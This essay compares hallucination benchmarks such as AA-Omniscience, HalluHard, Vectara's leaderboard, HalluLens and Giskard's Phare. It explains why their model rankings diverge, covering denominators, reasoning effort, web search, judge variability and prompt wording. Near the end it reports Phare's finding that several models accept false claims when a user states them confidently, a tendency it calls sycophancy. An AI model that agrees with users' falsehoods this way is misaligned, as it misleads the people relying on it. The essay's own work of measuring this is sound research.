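On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. It removed *saturated* questions, which models had come to answer too easily, and the 600 questions it had published with the first version. It also added new questions and fixed some that were ambiguous or had errors. The firm warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and that most models have a lower net score on the new version because of the questions, not because the models got worse.

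Nineteen models have scores on both versions. When they are ranked by hallucination rate, 9 of the 171 pairs switch order between versions, giving a Kendall's τ of about 0.89. This ranking is much more stable than that of the ten models on Vectara's two boards, where τ is 0.42. The comparison is also cleaner, because Artificial Analysis had already applied GPT-5.6 Luna to all its published results in August.

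Some of the rates still changed a lot. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 15.1% to 4.3%, and GLM-5.3 rose from 29.6% to 38.9%. If each model failed to answer about half the questions correctly, the margins of error would be about two points for Argon's change and three for GLM-5.3's, so chance probably doesn't explain either. Argon's drop didn't upset the ranking because its rate was already near the low end, which left few models to overtake. The new questions would make little difference to someone choosing the model with the lowest rate, but someone who required a rate below 10% would reject Argon on the old version and accept it on the new one.

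Removing easy questions can't account for much of this, because dropping a question changes a model's hallucination rate only if the model didn't answer it correctly. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 300 wrong and declines 100. Its index is 30, and its hallucination rate is 75%, or 300 of the 400 questions it didn't get right. If the testers remove 400 of the questions it got right, its index falls to −17 but its hallucination rate stays at 75%.

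Repaired questions are a more likely explanation for Argon's fall. A model that rarely guesses makes few real errors, so a large share of its recorded errors can be correct responses that the judge marked wrong because the reference answer was faulty. If Argon answered half the questions correctly on both versions, its wrong answers fell from about 7.6% of all questions to 2.2%. Errors in about one question in twenty would account for the difference, and that error rate is within the range Stanford HAI cites for well-known benchmarks. Artificial Analysis doesn't say how many questions it repaired, so this explanation remains a guess.

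Repairing reference answers also can't explain why GLM-5.3's rate rose, because repairs should lower a model's rate or leave it unchanged. GLM-5.3 may have guessed more often on the new questions, or the firm may have removed many of the questions the model used to decline. Computing both models' rates separately on the unchanged, repaired and new questions would be the best way to find out.

A new set of questions can also move individual models up or down the ranking because of its mix of subjects. In the 2025 results, the leading models in the six fields came from three developers. The overall ranking averages over these fields, so a law firm or a hospital may be better served by the ranking for its own field.

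### Repeats, public questions and close scores

Repeated runs also suggest that the order is fairly stable. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each and found that the standard deviation of the index was below 0.005. This must be on a scale from −1 to 1, since changing a single response from "not attempted" to "incorrect" moves the 100-point index by 0.017. The standard deviation is therefore less than half a point on the 100-point index. This small variation justifies the firm's decision to run each model only once, but it doesn't show how the scores would change with different questions, because every run used the same ones.

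Comparing scores on public and private questions comes closer to testing that. Artificial Analysis publishes part of the question set and keeps the rest private. For 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, net scores on the two parts had a correlation of r = 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. Two separate samples of questions therefore give nearly the same results overall.

The correlation is weaker evidence that the order of neighbouring models is stable, because a wide spread of scores across all the models raises r. If the 86 net scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, an r of 0.991 would still leave typical differences of about three points between a model's public and private scores, enough to swap models that are close together. The correlation is also for the net score, and the hallucination rate could be less stable. It also doesn't rule out that developers trained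 on the public questions, because the firm had replaced the old public set with one it was publishing for the first time. The comparison would be worth repeating in a year.

The highest net scores are 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. With 3,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two of these models is about four points, or three if their scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5. Carbon's lead over Fable 5.1 exceeds this margin, but the order of the two Claude models could be due to chance.

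Hallucination rates also tend to become less precise as models improve, because they are calculated only from non-correct responses, and better models have fewer of these. Command A+ has about 2,700 non-correct responses, and its rate has a margin of error of 1.3 points. Fable 5.1 has about 950 and a margin of 2.9 points. A model that answered 90% of the questions correctly would have 300, and if half of those were wrong answers, the margin would be nearly six points.

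### More reasoning, more wrong answers

Reasoning effort can change the published hallucination rate as much as a new judge or a new set of questions. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4.2% at medium effort and 11.4% at high effort. The firm's summary lists the two lowest rates as 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Carbon, both at high effort. Carbon's medium-effort rate would put it level with Argon.

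One plausible reason is that a model that reasons for longer comes up with more candidate answers and gives some that it would otherwise have withheld. If so, it should gain correct answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose Carbon's accuracy were 56% at medium effort, compared with about 59% at high effort. It would then be wrong on 1.8% of all questions at medium effort and 4.7% at high effort. Its hallucination rate would nearly triple, while its index would be 54 at both levels.

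By contrast, GPT-5 hallucinated less at high effort than at minimal effort on Vectara's old documents. The two results don't conflict. A model can use extra reasoning to check a summary against the source passage, but it has no source to check a date it recalls uncertainly. This is only a possible explanation because each result comes from one model, and the effect may differ for other models. On the old questions, GPT-6 Astra's index was 44 at high effort and 43 at the next higher setting, which is no detectable difference.

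Any quoted rate therefore needs to come with the setting and the version of the questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on the old questions. In November, it reported 59% for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort but on the new questions. The difference doesn't establish that the newer model hallucinates more, because GLM-5.3's rate rose by more than eight points between the two versions of the questions with no change of model.

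The 59% also doesn't mean that most of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are false. At that rate, it would answer about 18% of all questions incorrectly if it got 70% right, and about 24% if it got 60% right.

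## HalluHard and the effect of task format

In AA-Omniscience, the model answers with a name or a number, or declines to answer. In Vectara's benchmark, it summarizes a text it is given. Many people instead ask a chatbot an open question, read a long answer and then ask about something in it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in this kind of conversation, and its ranking has little in common with the other two. Of six well-known models, Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest hallucination rate on both AA-Omniscience and Vectara's new articles, and the highest on HalluHard.

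### From an opening question to a verdict

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an existing set, and a language model wrote another 50 in the style of California bar exams. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published by 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30. The medical questions come from clinical guidelines. The coding questions cover four programming languages. One question, for example, asks for five Scala libraries that keep a cluster of servers in sync.

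After the tested model answers, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. These depend on what the tested model wrote, so two of the three questions in each conversation differ from one model to the next. Every question also comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text. In the legal version, every sentence that relies on an authority must end with a citation.

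For law, research and medicine, the testers check the replies claim by claim:

1. A language model extracts each claim that comes with a citation, and skips hedges and expressions of uncertainty.
2. Another model writes search queries and collects five candidate sources at a time, for up to five rounds, until it has enough evidence.
3. The software downloads the full text of the most promising sources, including PDFs, and keeps the passages that best match the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
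4. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, gives one verdict on whether the cited source exists and another on whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination.

The second verdict catches errors that a check for invented references would miss. In one example, a model cites the real paper on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, as support for the claim that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper in fact requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

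The hallucination rate is the share of verifiable claims that fail. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of these three fields and sampled five claims per reply, which gives at most 1,500 claims per model and field. For coding, the judge reads the whole reply, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in it, and fails the reply if any package, installation command or function call is wrong. The overall rate is the plain average of the four fields' rates, so it mixes per-claim rates with a per-reply rate.

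Hallucination rates on HalluHard are very high. GPT-5 with its reasoning switched off has a rate of 71.8%. On LongFact, an earlier test that also checks long answers claim by claim, models in the GPT-5 family get down to about 1% without web search. LongFact's topics are well documented online, while many of HalluHard's are obscure. HalluHard also counts a true claim as a hallucination if its citation is wrong.

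### How well the judge agrees with people

Two postgraduate students extracted and labelled the claims in ten replies to research questions. The table compares three automatic judges with the labels the students settled on.

| | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
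| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, which reads only search snippets | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The sample was limited to ten replies, containing about 120 claims, because the students had to read the academic papers first and needed around ten hours. With so few claims, the 87.9% has a margin of error of about six points. The judge's lead over the OpenAI model on the same verdict is about four claims. In a separate check, one annotator reviewed the judge's verdicts on 100 legal claims and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content.

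These agreement figures also don't show how much the judge shrinks the gaps between models. Suppose 80% of the claims are hallucinations. A judge that catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 12% of the sound claims agrees with people 88% of the time, and its s − f is 0.76. A judge that catches 95% and wrongly flags 40% also agrees 88% of the time, but its s − f is 0.55. The second judge would shrink a true ten-point gap to 5.5 points and overstate the hallucination rates of models whose claims are mostly sound.

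Many of the disagreements between the judge and the human annotators were about strictness. The judge rejected a physics reference because the model had written that the article ended on page 644 instead of 645, while a human annotator accepted it. In other cases the judge was too lenient, for example accepting a claim that went further than its source. Neither kind of disagreement would change the ranking if it affected all models equally, but the judge has more details to reject when a model gives page ranges and exact quotations.

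GPT-5-mini is also one of the tested models, and it wrote the research and medical questions. HalluHard does not report a test of whether it favours OpenAI's models. In the FACTS Grounding panel, GPT-4o scored itself about 3.6 points higher than the other judges did, so favouritism could explain a narrow lead for an OpenAI model here.

### Six models on three tests

Six models have published rates on HalluHard without web search, on the first version of AA-Omniscience and on Vectara's new articles.

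| Model | HalluHard | AA-Omniscience v1 | Vectara, new articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 53.8% (1st) | 81.2% (4th) | 10.8% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% (2nd) | 61.0% (3rd) | 10.9% (3rd) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% (3rd) | 91.5% (5th) | 13.6% (6th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% (4th) | 49.1% (2nd) | 12.0% (4th) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.5% (5th) | 93.0% (6th) | 13.5% (5th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% (6th) | 25.7% (1st) | 9.8% (1st) |

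Kendall's τ is −0.20 between HalluHard and AA-Omniscience, 0.07 between HalluHard and Vectara, and 0.47 between AA-Omniscience and Vectara. Even 0.47 is weak evidence of agreement, since two random orders of six models agree at least that well about one time in seven.

Haiku accounts for much of the disagreement with HalluHard. Without it, τ between HalluHard and Vectara rises to 0.6, and the two tests rank only two of the ten remaining pairs of models in opposite orders. One of those pairs is Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which are 0.1 points apart on Vectara's articles, well within the margin of error of about one point. HalluHard and AA-Omniscience still agree poorly without Haiku, with a τ of 0.2.

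The conflict is clearest among the three Claude models, because they come from one developer and one generation. On HalluHard, the hallucination rate falls as the models get larger, from 79.5% for Haiku to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. On AA-Omniscience, it rises from 25.7% to 49.1% and 61.0%. The two tests therefore rank the three models in opposite orders, and every gap is too large to be sampling error.

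The three leaderboards may have used different reasoning settings for models listed under the same name. On HalluHard, GPT-5.2 ran at medium effort and the Claude and Gemini models ran at high effort, which were their defaults. GPT-5.2's place on HalluHard doesn't depend on this setting, because its rate with reasoning off, 58.8%, is still the lowest of the six. The setting could matter more on AA-Omniscience, where Gemini 4 Carbon's rate nearly triples between medium and high effort.

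Model rankings vary much less between HalluHard's subjects than between different tests. The six models come in the same order in law, research and medicine, although their hallucination rates differ widely between subjects. GPT-5.2 has a rate of 33.5% in law and 75.3% in research. The perfect match in order is partly luck, because some models are very close, with only 0.5 points separating Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet in medicine. In coding, where the judge scores whole replies, two of the 15 pairs change places (τ = 0.73) because Opus and Gemini 3 Pro move ahead of GPT-5.2. When the task and judge stayed the same, changing the subject changed the rates a lot but had little effect on the order.

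### Why Haiku is first and last

Haiku keeps its hallucination rate down on AA-Omniscience by declining more questions than other models. Figures published in 2025 imply that it answered about 16% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly, and declined most of the rest. It has little chance to do the same on HalluHard. Hedged claims don't count against a model there, but Fan and colleagues found far fewer abstentions in long answers than in short ones. The instruction to cite a source for every claim probably adds to the pressure to answer, because a model that doesn't know the case law still has to produce a case name, a volume and a page number.

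This alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose a small model can correctly answer 20% of the questions on a test and declines four fifths of the rest. It gets 16% of all questions wrong, and its rate by the AA-Omniscience formula is 16/80, or 20%. A larger model can correctly answer 50% but declines only a fifth of the rest, so it gets 40% wrong and its rate is 40/50, or 80%. If both have to write a long answer and neither declines anything, 80% of the small model's claims are wrong and 50% of the larger one's. The order reverses even though neither model has changed.

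Vectara's articles supply the facts, so gaps in Haiku's knowledge matter little there. Models are instead marked down for adding anything the passage lacks, even if it is true. Fan and colleagues argue that tests of this kind are therefore hard to separate from tests of instruction-following, meaning whether a model uses only the given text when told to. A model with more knowledge has more to add, which might be why Gemini 3 Pro ranks third on HalluHard but last on these summaries, although nobody has shown that its flagged statements are true additions.

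The tests also divide by different totals. HalluHard divides by the claims a model made, AA-Omniscience by the questions it failed to answer correctly, and Vectara by the summaries it wrote. HalluHard's measure is the closest to a rate per attempted answer, and scoring AA-Omniscience that way brings its results closer to HalluHard's. In the 2025 AA-Omniscience results, Haiku's published rate was far lower than Claude 4.1 Opus's, but of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, 58% of Haiku's were wrong, compared with about 46% of Opus's. This Opus is older than the one in the table, but the example suggests that some of the conflict between HalluHard and AA-Omniscience comes from the choice of total and would disappear if both used the same one.

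### What web search changes

Testers can turn search on or off while keeping the questions and the judge the same. On HalluHard, turning it on reverses the order of the two leading models. Without search, GPT-5.2 has a lower hallucination rate than Opus 4.5 (53.8% versus 60.0%), but with search its rate is higher (38.2% versus 30.2%). The order also changes in each of the four fields.

| Field | GPT-5.2, no search | Opus 4.5, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, search |
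|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 44.8% | 35.6% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 84.0% | 52.6% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 85.6% | 48.8% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 25.7% | 15.8% | 29.0% |

In law, Opus's lead with search is within the margin of error, which is at least 3.4 points on 1,500 claims. The leads in the other three fields are well outside it. Search favored GPT-5.2 only in coding, where it halved that model's hallucination rate but did not lower Opus's. Turning search on therefore changes the better choice for a programmer from Opus to GPT-5.2, and for a medical writer from GPT-5.2 to Opus.

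For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two verdicts separately. Without search, 28.1% of GPT-5.2's claims and 38.6% of Opus's had a faulty reference. Search brought both rates down to about 7%, but the models then differed in how often the source failed to support the claim: 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and 29.5% for Opus.

The likely reason is that the two models cite different kinds of sources. Claude more often cited encyclopedic pages, and GPT more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model that has read only an abstract will often get the details wrong, while one that cites a web page can copy from its text. Opus's lower rate does reflect that more of its citations support what it wrote. But a scientist who wants the original papers might still prefer GPT-5.2 and check its claims, and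 the ranking doesn't account for that.

The judge also limited which models could be ranked with search. It could not open the links that Google's search service returned, so Fan and colleagues left out the Gemini models with search. The open models had no built-in search. The ranking with search therefore covers only two models, from two companies.

Search leaves little room to rank models on short questions. GPT-5 in thinking mode reaches 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA with search, and an estimated 3% of the test's reference answers are wrong. A perfect model would therefore score around 97%, only about two points higher. With search on HalluHard, the better of the two models still fails on 30% of its claims, so the test can separate them.

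### Reasoning effort and later replies

Fan and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort on the legal questions. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus's rate was almost flat, at 46.2% for low effort, 44.7% for medium and 44.8% for high. GPT-5.2's rate was 19 points lower than Opus's when both used high effort, but with reasoning off it was about the same as Opus's at any of these three settings.

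The rise between low and medium effort may be chance. If the claims were independent, the 4.7-point rise would exceed the margin of error of about 3.3 points. But up to fifteen claims come from one conversation, and a model that makes an error about a case tends to repeat it. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between claims from the same conversation, the margin roughly doubles to more than six points. The drop from no reasoning to any reasoning exceeds the margin of error under either assumption.

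The effect doesn't hold for every model. DeepSeek's chat and reasoning modes have overall hallucination rates of 75.8% and 76.8%. With reasoning, GPT-5's rate fell from 50.3% to 41.2% in coding overall but rose from 28.7% to 34.7% in Python. More effort also led GPT-5.2 and Opus to cite more sources, with Opus going from 734 different sources at low effort to 1,073 at high effort. Because HalluHard samples the same number of claims from short and long replies, an answer that is twice as long can contain twice as many false claims without changing the rate.

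Hallucination rates in HalluHard also changed with the number of replies. In law, research and medicine, they rose from the first reply to the third. Models see their own earlier answers, and they repeated some of their false references. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-reply references, while Opus repeated 10 of 256. In coding, rates fell because the conversations tended to start with a broad request and narrow to a single function. A version of HalluHard that stopped after one reply would therefore give lower rates in law, research and medicine, and a higher rate in coding.

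Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, hardly affected overall hallucination rates. Opus's rate was 60.0% at one setting and 59.6% at another, and the rate for GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model, moved by 0.4 points across three settings. But GLM-4.7's rate in law moved by as much as 4.8 points. Results for a single field are therefore likely to contain about that much noise, and averages much less.

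### When declining is right and when it is wrong

*HalluLens* combines several tasks in one framework instead of producing a single number. It separates *extrinsic* hallucinations, which are inconsistent with a model's training data, from *intrinsic* ones, which are inconsistent with the text the user supplied.

The benchmark tests extrinsic hallucination with three tasks: the short-answer PreciseWikiQA, the long-answer LongWiki, and NonExistentRefusal, which asks about invented things, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. It reuses existing tests for intrinsic hallucination.

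PreciseWikiQA is based on the assumption that every leading model has trained on Wikipedia, so an ideal model would answer all of its questions. It would also accept none of the false premises in NonExistentRefusal. A program that always replied "I don't know" would get a perfect score on NonExistentRefusal but answer nothing in PreciseWikiQA. Llama-3.1-8B behaves much like that program, declining 83% of the PreciseWikiQA questions. A benchmark with only one of these tasks could rank such a model near the top or near the bottom, depending on the task, without any scoring error.

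Models may also handle invented items better than obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions in five fields, some about fabricated artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones (for example, the dimensions of a painting from a small gallery). Models tended to decline the questions about fabricated items and guess on the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that a real but rare item leaves some trace in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. A model could therefore do well on NonExistentRefusal and still invent details about a little-known paper. In the same experiment, reasoning made GPT-5.2 decline more often, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

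Fan and colleagues share the *HalluLens* definition but object to its use of Wikipedia as the standard for long answers. A model may have learned a fact from another website, so a mismatch with one article doesn't prove that the fact was missing from the training data. HalluHard therefore requires citations. However, it also counts a correct fact as a hallucination when the model can't identify its source.

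### One set of models, two scores

The University of Hong Kong's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models Hallucination Control* (2025) gives separate scores for factuality and faithfulness and averages them into a final score. Higher scores are better. OpenAI's o3 scored 49 for factuality and 100 for faithfulness, while xAI's Grok 4 scored 71 and 80. Their final scores were 75 and 76, so a buyer who looked only at those would miss that Grok 4 was much better at answering from memory and o3 was much better at sticking to a document.

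Among the top 12 models, 31 pairs are in the same order on factuality and faithfulness, 26 are in the opposite order, and nine are tied on one of the two scores. The scores are barely related in this group, but including only the top models exaggerates the disagreement, because a model that scores poorly on one measure can reach the top 12 only by scoring well on the other. Including models that are weak at both would probably make the two scores agree better.

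The faithfulness scores of these models are all multiples of four, as they would be on a 25-item test. If so, a score of 96 is one item short of perfect, and the 20-point gap between o3 and Grok 4 is five items, which is close to the limit of what chance could explain. HKU's results fit the idea that a model can be strong in one of the two abilities and weaker in the other, but they are too coarse to measure the size of the difference.

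### Multiple choice and free text

Testers can also ask the same question as multiple choice. Software can then compare the chosen letter with the answer key, so no judge is needed. As long as the key is right, this avoids both missed hallucinations and false alarms. TruthfulQA comes in both open-ended and multiple-choice forms for this reason.

Multiple choice changes the task in two ways, however. The model only has to recognize the right answer, which is easier than recalling it. And a standard multiple-choice test doesn't let the model decline, so a model that would have said "I don't know" has to guess. With four options, a model that can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest gets (1 − *k*) × 3/4 of all questions wrong. If the same model writes its own answers and declines a share *a* of the questions it can't answer, it gets (1 − *k*)(1 − *a*) of all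 questions wrong.

Suppose model A can answer 60% of the questions correctly and never declines, while model B can answer 50% correctly and declines 80% of the rest. In free text, A gets 40% of all questions wrong and B gets 10% wrong. In multiple choice, A gets 30% wrong and B gets 37.5% wrong, so the ranking reverses. If neither model ever declined, A would have the lower error rate in both formats.

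Real models can often rule out one or two options, so their guesses aren't random, and models that do this well gain more from the multiple-choice format. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option would bring back some of the abstentions, though a model may choose a listed option more readily than it would volunteer the same words. A fair trial would give the same models the same questions in at least three forms (multiple choice, a short answer and a long answer with citations), at one reasoning setting. It would report the share of all questions answered wrongly in each form, so that differences in the denominator could not be mistaken for differences between formats.

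### Are the tests in conflict?

One reply is that the tests measure different abilities, so we shouldn't expect their rankings to agree, and disagreement doesn't mean that any test is faulty. A short-answer test that allows refusals measures whether a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge. A summarization test measures whether it sticks to a text, and HalluHard measures whether it can support detailed claims with real sources. *HalluLens* similarly argues that hallucination and factuality need separate benchmarks and separate remedies. Declining to answer prevents a hallucination but adds no knowledge, while giving a model documents adds knowledge but also creates the risk that it will misrepresent them.

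The evidence mostly supports this reply. If the disagreement were noise, results within each test would also be inconsistent. But HalluHard ranks the models in the same order in three fields, and net scores on the public and private parts of AA-Omniscience agree closely. Fan and colleagues also cite a finding by Ravichander and others that larger models do better on tasks where the model should respond, but not necessarily on tasks where it should refuse. That matches the reversal among the three Claude models.

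The reply doesn't explain every change in the rankings, though. Dividing by non-correct answers instead of attempted ones can change the order, as can running a model at a different effort setting under the same name, and neither tests a different ability. The sprinter comparison also assumes that readers know which test produced each figure, but all three figures are called "hallucination rate". One company could announce a rate of 26% for Haiku and another could announce 80%, and both would be quoting a published result correctly.

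Averaging the three rankings can hide how much a model's rank varies between tests. By average position, GPT-5.2 comes first among the six models, and Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 tie for second. Opus is second or third on every test, so its average describes it fairly. Haiku is first on two tests but last on the third, so a buyer who chose it for long answers with citations would get the lowest-ranked of the six models for that task.

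## Rewording the question, rewording the judge's instructions, and asking again

HalluHard, AA-Omniscience and Vectara's leaderboard use different tasks, but results can change even when the task stays the same. Testers can reword the question given to the tested models, reword the judge's instructions while keeping the same answers, or rerun the test unchanged. Language models generate text partly at random, so two identical runs rarely give identical results. A new wording therefore matters only if it changes the results more than an unchanged rerun does.

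### Running the same judge twice

The most detailed measurement of what happens when a judge is asked again with the same instructions comes from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two models' answers to the same question. It measures preference, not hallucination, but the judge faces the same kind of borderline decisions. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) took stored answers to 500 questions from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, and had GPT-4.1 judge them three times at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a scale where 50 means the two models are level. But on average, 21.2% of the questions changed outcome between two runs, for example from a win to a tie.

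The score stayed steady because the changes in the judge's verdicts mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, the verdict changed on 105 questions, 56 in GPT-4.1 mini's favour and 49 against it. Close calls were the least stable. Verdicts changed on 43% of the questions the judge had scored as ties, compared with about 5% of those with the clearest winners.

A one-point change was enough to move GPT-4.1 mini on a longer leaderboard. When Yorke combined each run with Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th. Several neighbouring models were within about two points of each other.

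The changes don't always cancel out. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports four passes by one judge, Kimi K3, over the same 100 replies. The judge rated 57 replies usable on the first pass, then 46, 49 and 52. Thirteen verdicts changed between the first two passes. Since the total fell by 11, twelve must have gone from usable to unusable and one the other way. If testers had graded one model on the first pass and a rival on the second, they could have seen an 11-point gap between two equally good models.

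Other judges barely vary. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), three models each marked 165 student assignments five times. Claude's marks stayed in the same grade band for 98.2% of the assignments, Gemini's for 99.4% and GPT's for 86.7%. Repeatability also depends on the instructions. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to give its verdict without reasoning first, only 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changed on a repeat. Testers therefore have to measure how much verdicts vary with their own judge and instructions. Even a perfectly repeatable judge may make the same mistake every time.

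### Rewording the judge's instructions

Yorke also changed what the instructions asked for. One version told the judge to put accuracy first, and 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the standard instructions. Rerunning the two versions unchanged altered about 20% of outcomes, so the new instructions accounted for only 6.7 points of the difference, and GPT-4.1 mini's score moved by half a point. The version without reasoning, which also dropped several other instructions, changed 41.6% of outcomes, 28.2 points more than repetition would explain. It lowered the score by 4.1 points, mainly because the judge declared many more ties.

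Those versions differed in meaning. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026), Subasic, Levert and colleagues at the freelancing company Upwork tested instructions that were supposed to mean the same thing. They took standard judge instructions and had a language model write four paraphrases of each. With one wording, for example, the judge checks whether a response is understandable, and with another, whether it is clear and easy to comprehend.

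With the wording fixed and the temperature near zero, the judges gave identical verdicts on 89.8% of items over five runs, and Fleiss' κ was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. Across the five wordings, κ fell to 0.40 or 0.24, depending on the averaging method. Human annotators using the same set of wordings reached 0.80, so the paraphrases affected people's verdicts much less than the judges'.

However, annotators rated the equivalence of the paraphrases at only 76 out of 100, and Subasic and colleagues suggest that "clear and easy" may set a higher bar than "understandable". Repeating the same prompt can also reduce agreement as much as rewording it. With identical wording, κ was 0.39 when the temperature was 0.7 instead of near zero.

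To see whether rewording changes a ranking, the researchers had one judge rate four models (GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus) under all five wordings.

| What the judge rated | Average τ between wordings | Comparisons with a different top model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday dialogue (DailyDialog) | 1.00 | 0 of 4 |
| Dialogue on set topics (Topical-Chat) | 0.83 | 1 of 4 |
| Dialogue in a given persona | 0.80 | 2 of 4 |
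| Summary quality (SummEval) | 0.64 | 2 of 4 |
| Correctness of answers (SQuAD v2) | 0.18 | 3 of 4 |

On SQuAD v2, a reading test, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to fourth. Models' rank positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings. Subasic and colleagues report a similar 40.0% for summary quality. But a τ of 0.64 means only about 18% of model pairs switched order, so τ is safer for comparing tasks.

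The wording affected individual ratings more for open-ended dialogue, where κ averaged 0.28 over the five judge models, than for correctness, where it averaged 0.47. Yet the dialogue rankings stayed largely stable, while the correctness ranking changed greatly. The most likely reason is the size of the gaps between the ranked models' scores. SQuAD v2 dates from 2018 and asks for short answers, so four strong models probably all score close to the top, and a few changed verdicts can then reorder them.

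Suppose a judge passes 92 of 100 answers from one model and 90 of 100 from another. On a second run, it changes its verdict on ten of each model's answers, about the rate in the fixed-wording runs, and each change is equally likely to go either way. By a rough calculation, the two-answer lead would reverse about 25% of the time and become a tie another 16% of the time. With 1,000 answers from each model and the same percentages, the lead would reverse only about 7% of the time.

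Subasic and colleagues used 100 items per task and averaged their results over three such sets. This makes the average τ more precise, but each ranking is still based on only 100 items. They also report no τ for repeated runs with unchanged wording, so some of the fall to 0.18 could come from rerunning the test rather than rewording it. With four models, a single swapped pair lowers τ by about 0.33. The result is good evidence that a ranking of close models on 100 items is fragile, but weaker evidence that the changes in wording caused the fall.

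None of these rankings measured hallucination directly. The closest task in the study was groundedness, in which the judge rates whether an answer follows from the evidence supplied. Groundedness ratings were the steadiest, with an average κ of 0.69 between wordings, but they varied widely by judge, from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5, which is as high as the figure for unchanged wording. Rewording may therefore have little effect on a faithfulness benchmark with a well-chosen judge, although the researchers did not test groundedness rankings.

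Finding the best wording would not help much, because different wordings did best on different datasets and by tiny margins. Averaging the ratings from all five wordings worked better. On three datasets with human scores, the average correlated with people's ratings at 0.54 or 0.55, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single wording. Keeping only the items on which more than half the wordings agreed raised the correlation to as much as 0.63, but this discards the hard cases. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from judging five times rather than from using five wordings.

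### Asking for a short answer

Rewording the question changes what the tested model writes. Giskard, a company that sells testing for AI systems, measures this effect in its *Phare* benchmark. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) used it to test 17 models in English, French and Spanish on two kinds of rewording.

The first experiment used 876 prompts with questions based mostly on satirical articles. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party wins an election, and a model that answers "Italy" has presented satire as fact. A model passed if it avoided doing this, even if it only said that it knew of no such plan. The instructions asked for a brief or concise answer in 446 of the prompts, and were neutral or absent in the other 430.

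Asking for brief answers made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse, by up to 20%. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, argues that a good rebuttal is long, so a model told to be brief must choose between a short false answer and an unhelpful refusal. This can't be the whole explanation, because "there is no such plan" is short and would pass. A request for a few words may instead suggest that the user expects a name or a number, much as a quiz question does.

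Phare's finding is relevant to other benchmarks because Vectara's new prompt limits the length of summaries, and answers in AA-Omniscience must be a name, a date or a number. These limits could hurt some models more than others, though Phare's result is for questions with false premises and may not carry over to summaries.

### Stating a falsehood with confidence

The second experiment used 580 prompts containing false or unproven claims, such as conspiracy theories, urban legends and invented diseases. The wording ranged from unsure ("Could it be true that…") to confident, with the user saying that many people agree or citing a very clever teacher. A model passed if it rejected the claim, expressed doubt or declined to discuss it. Confident wording made 10 of the 17 models significantly worse, by up to 15%. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user *sycophancy*.

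The two rewordings often affected different models:

| | Worse when told to be brief | No clear effect of brevity |
|---|---|---|
| **Worse with confident users** | Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, Grok 2, DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek-V3 (original), GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B |
| **No clear effect of confidence** | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

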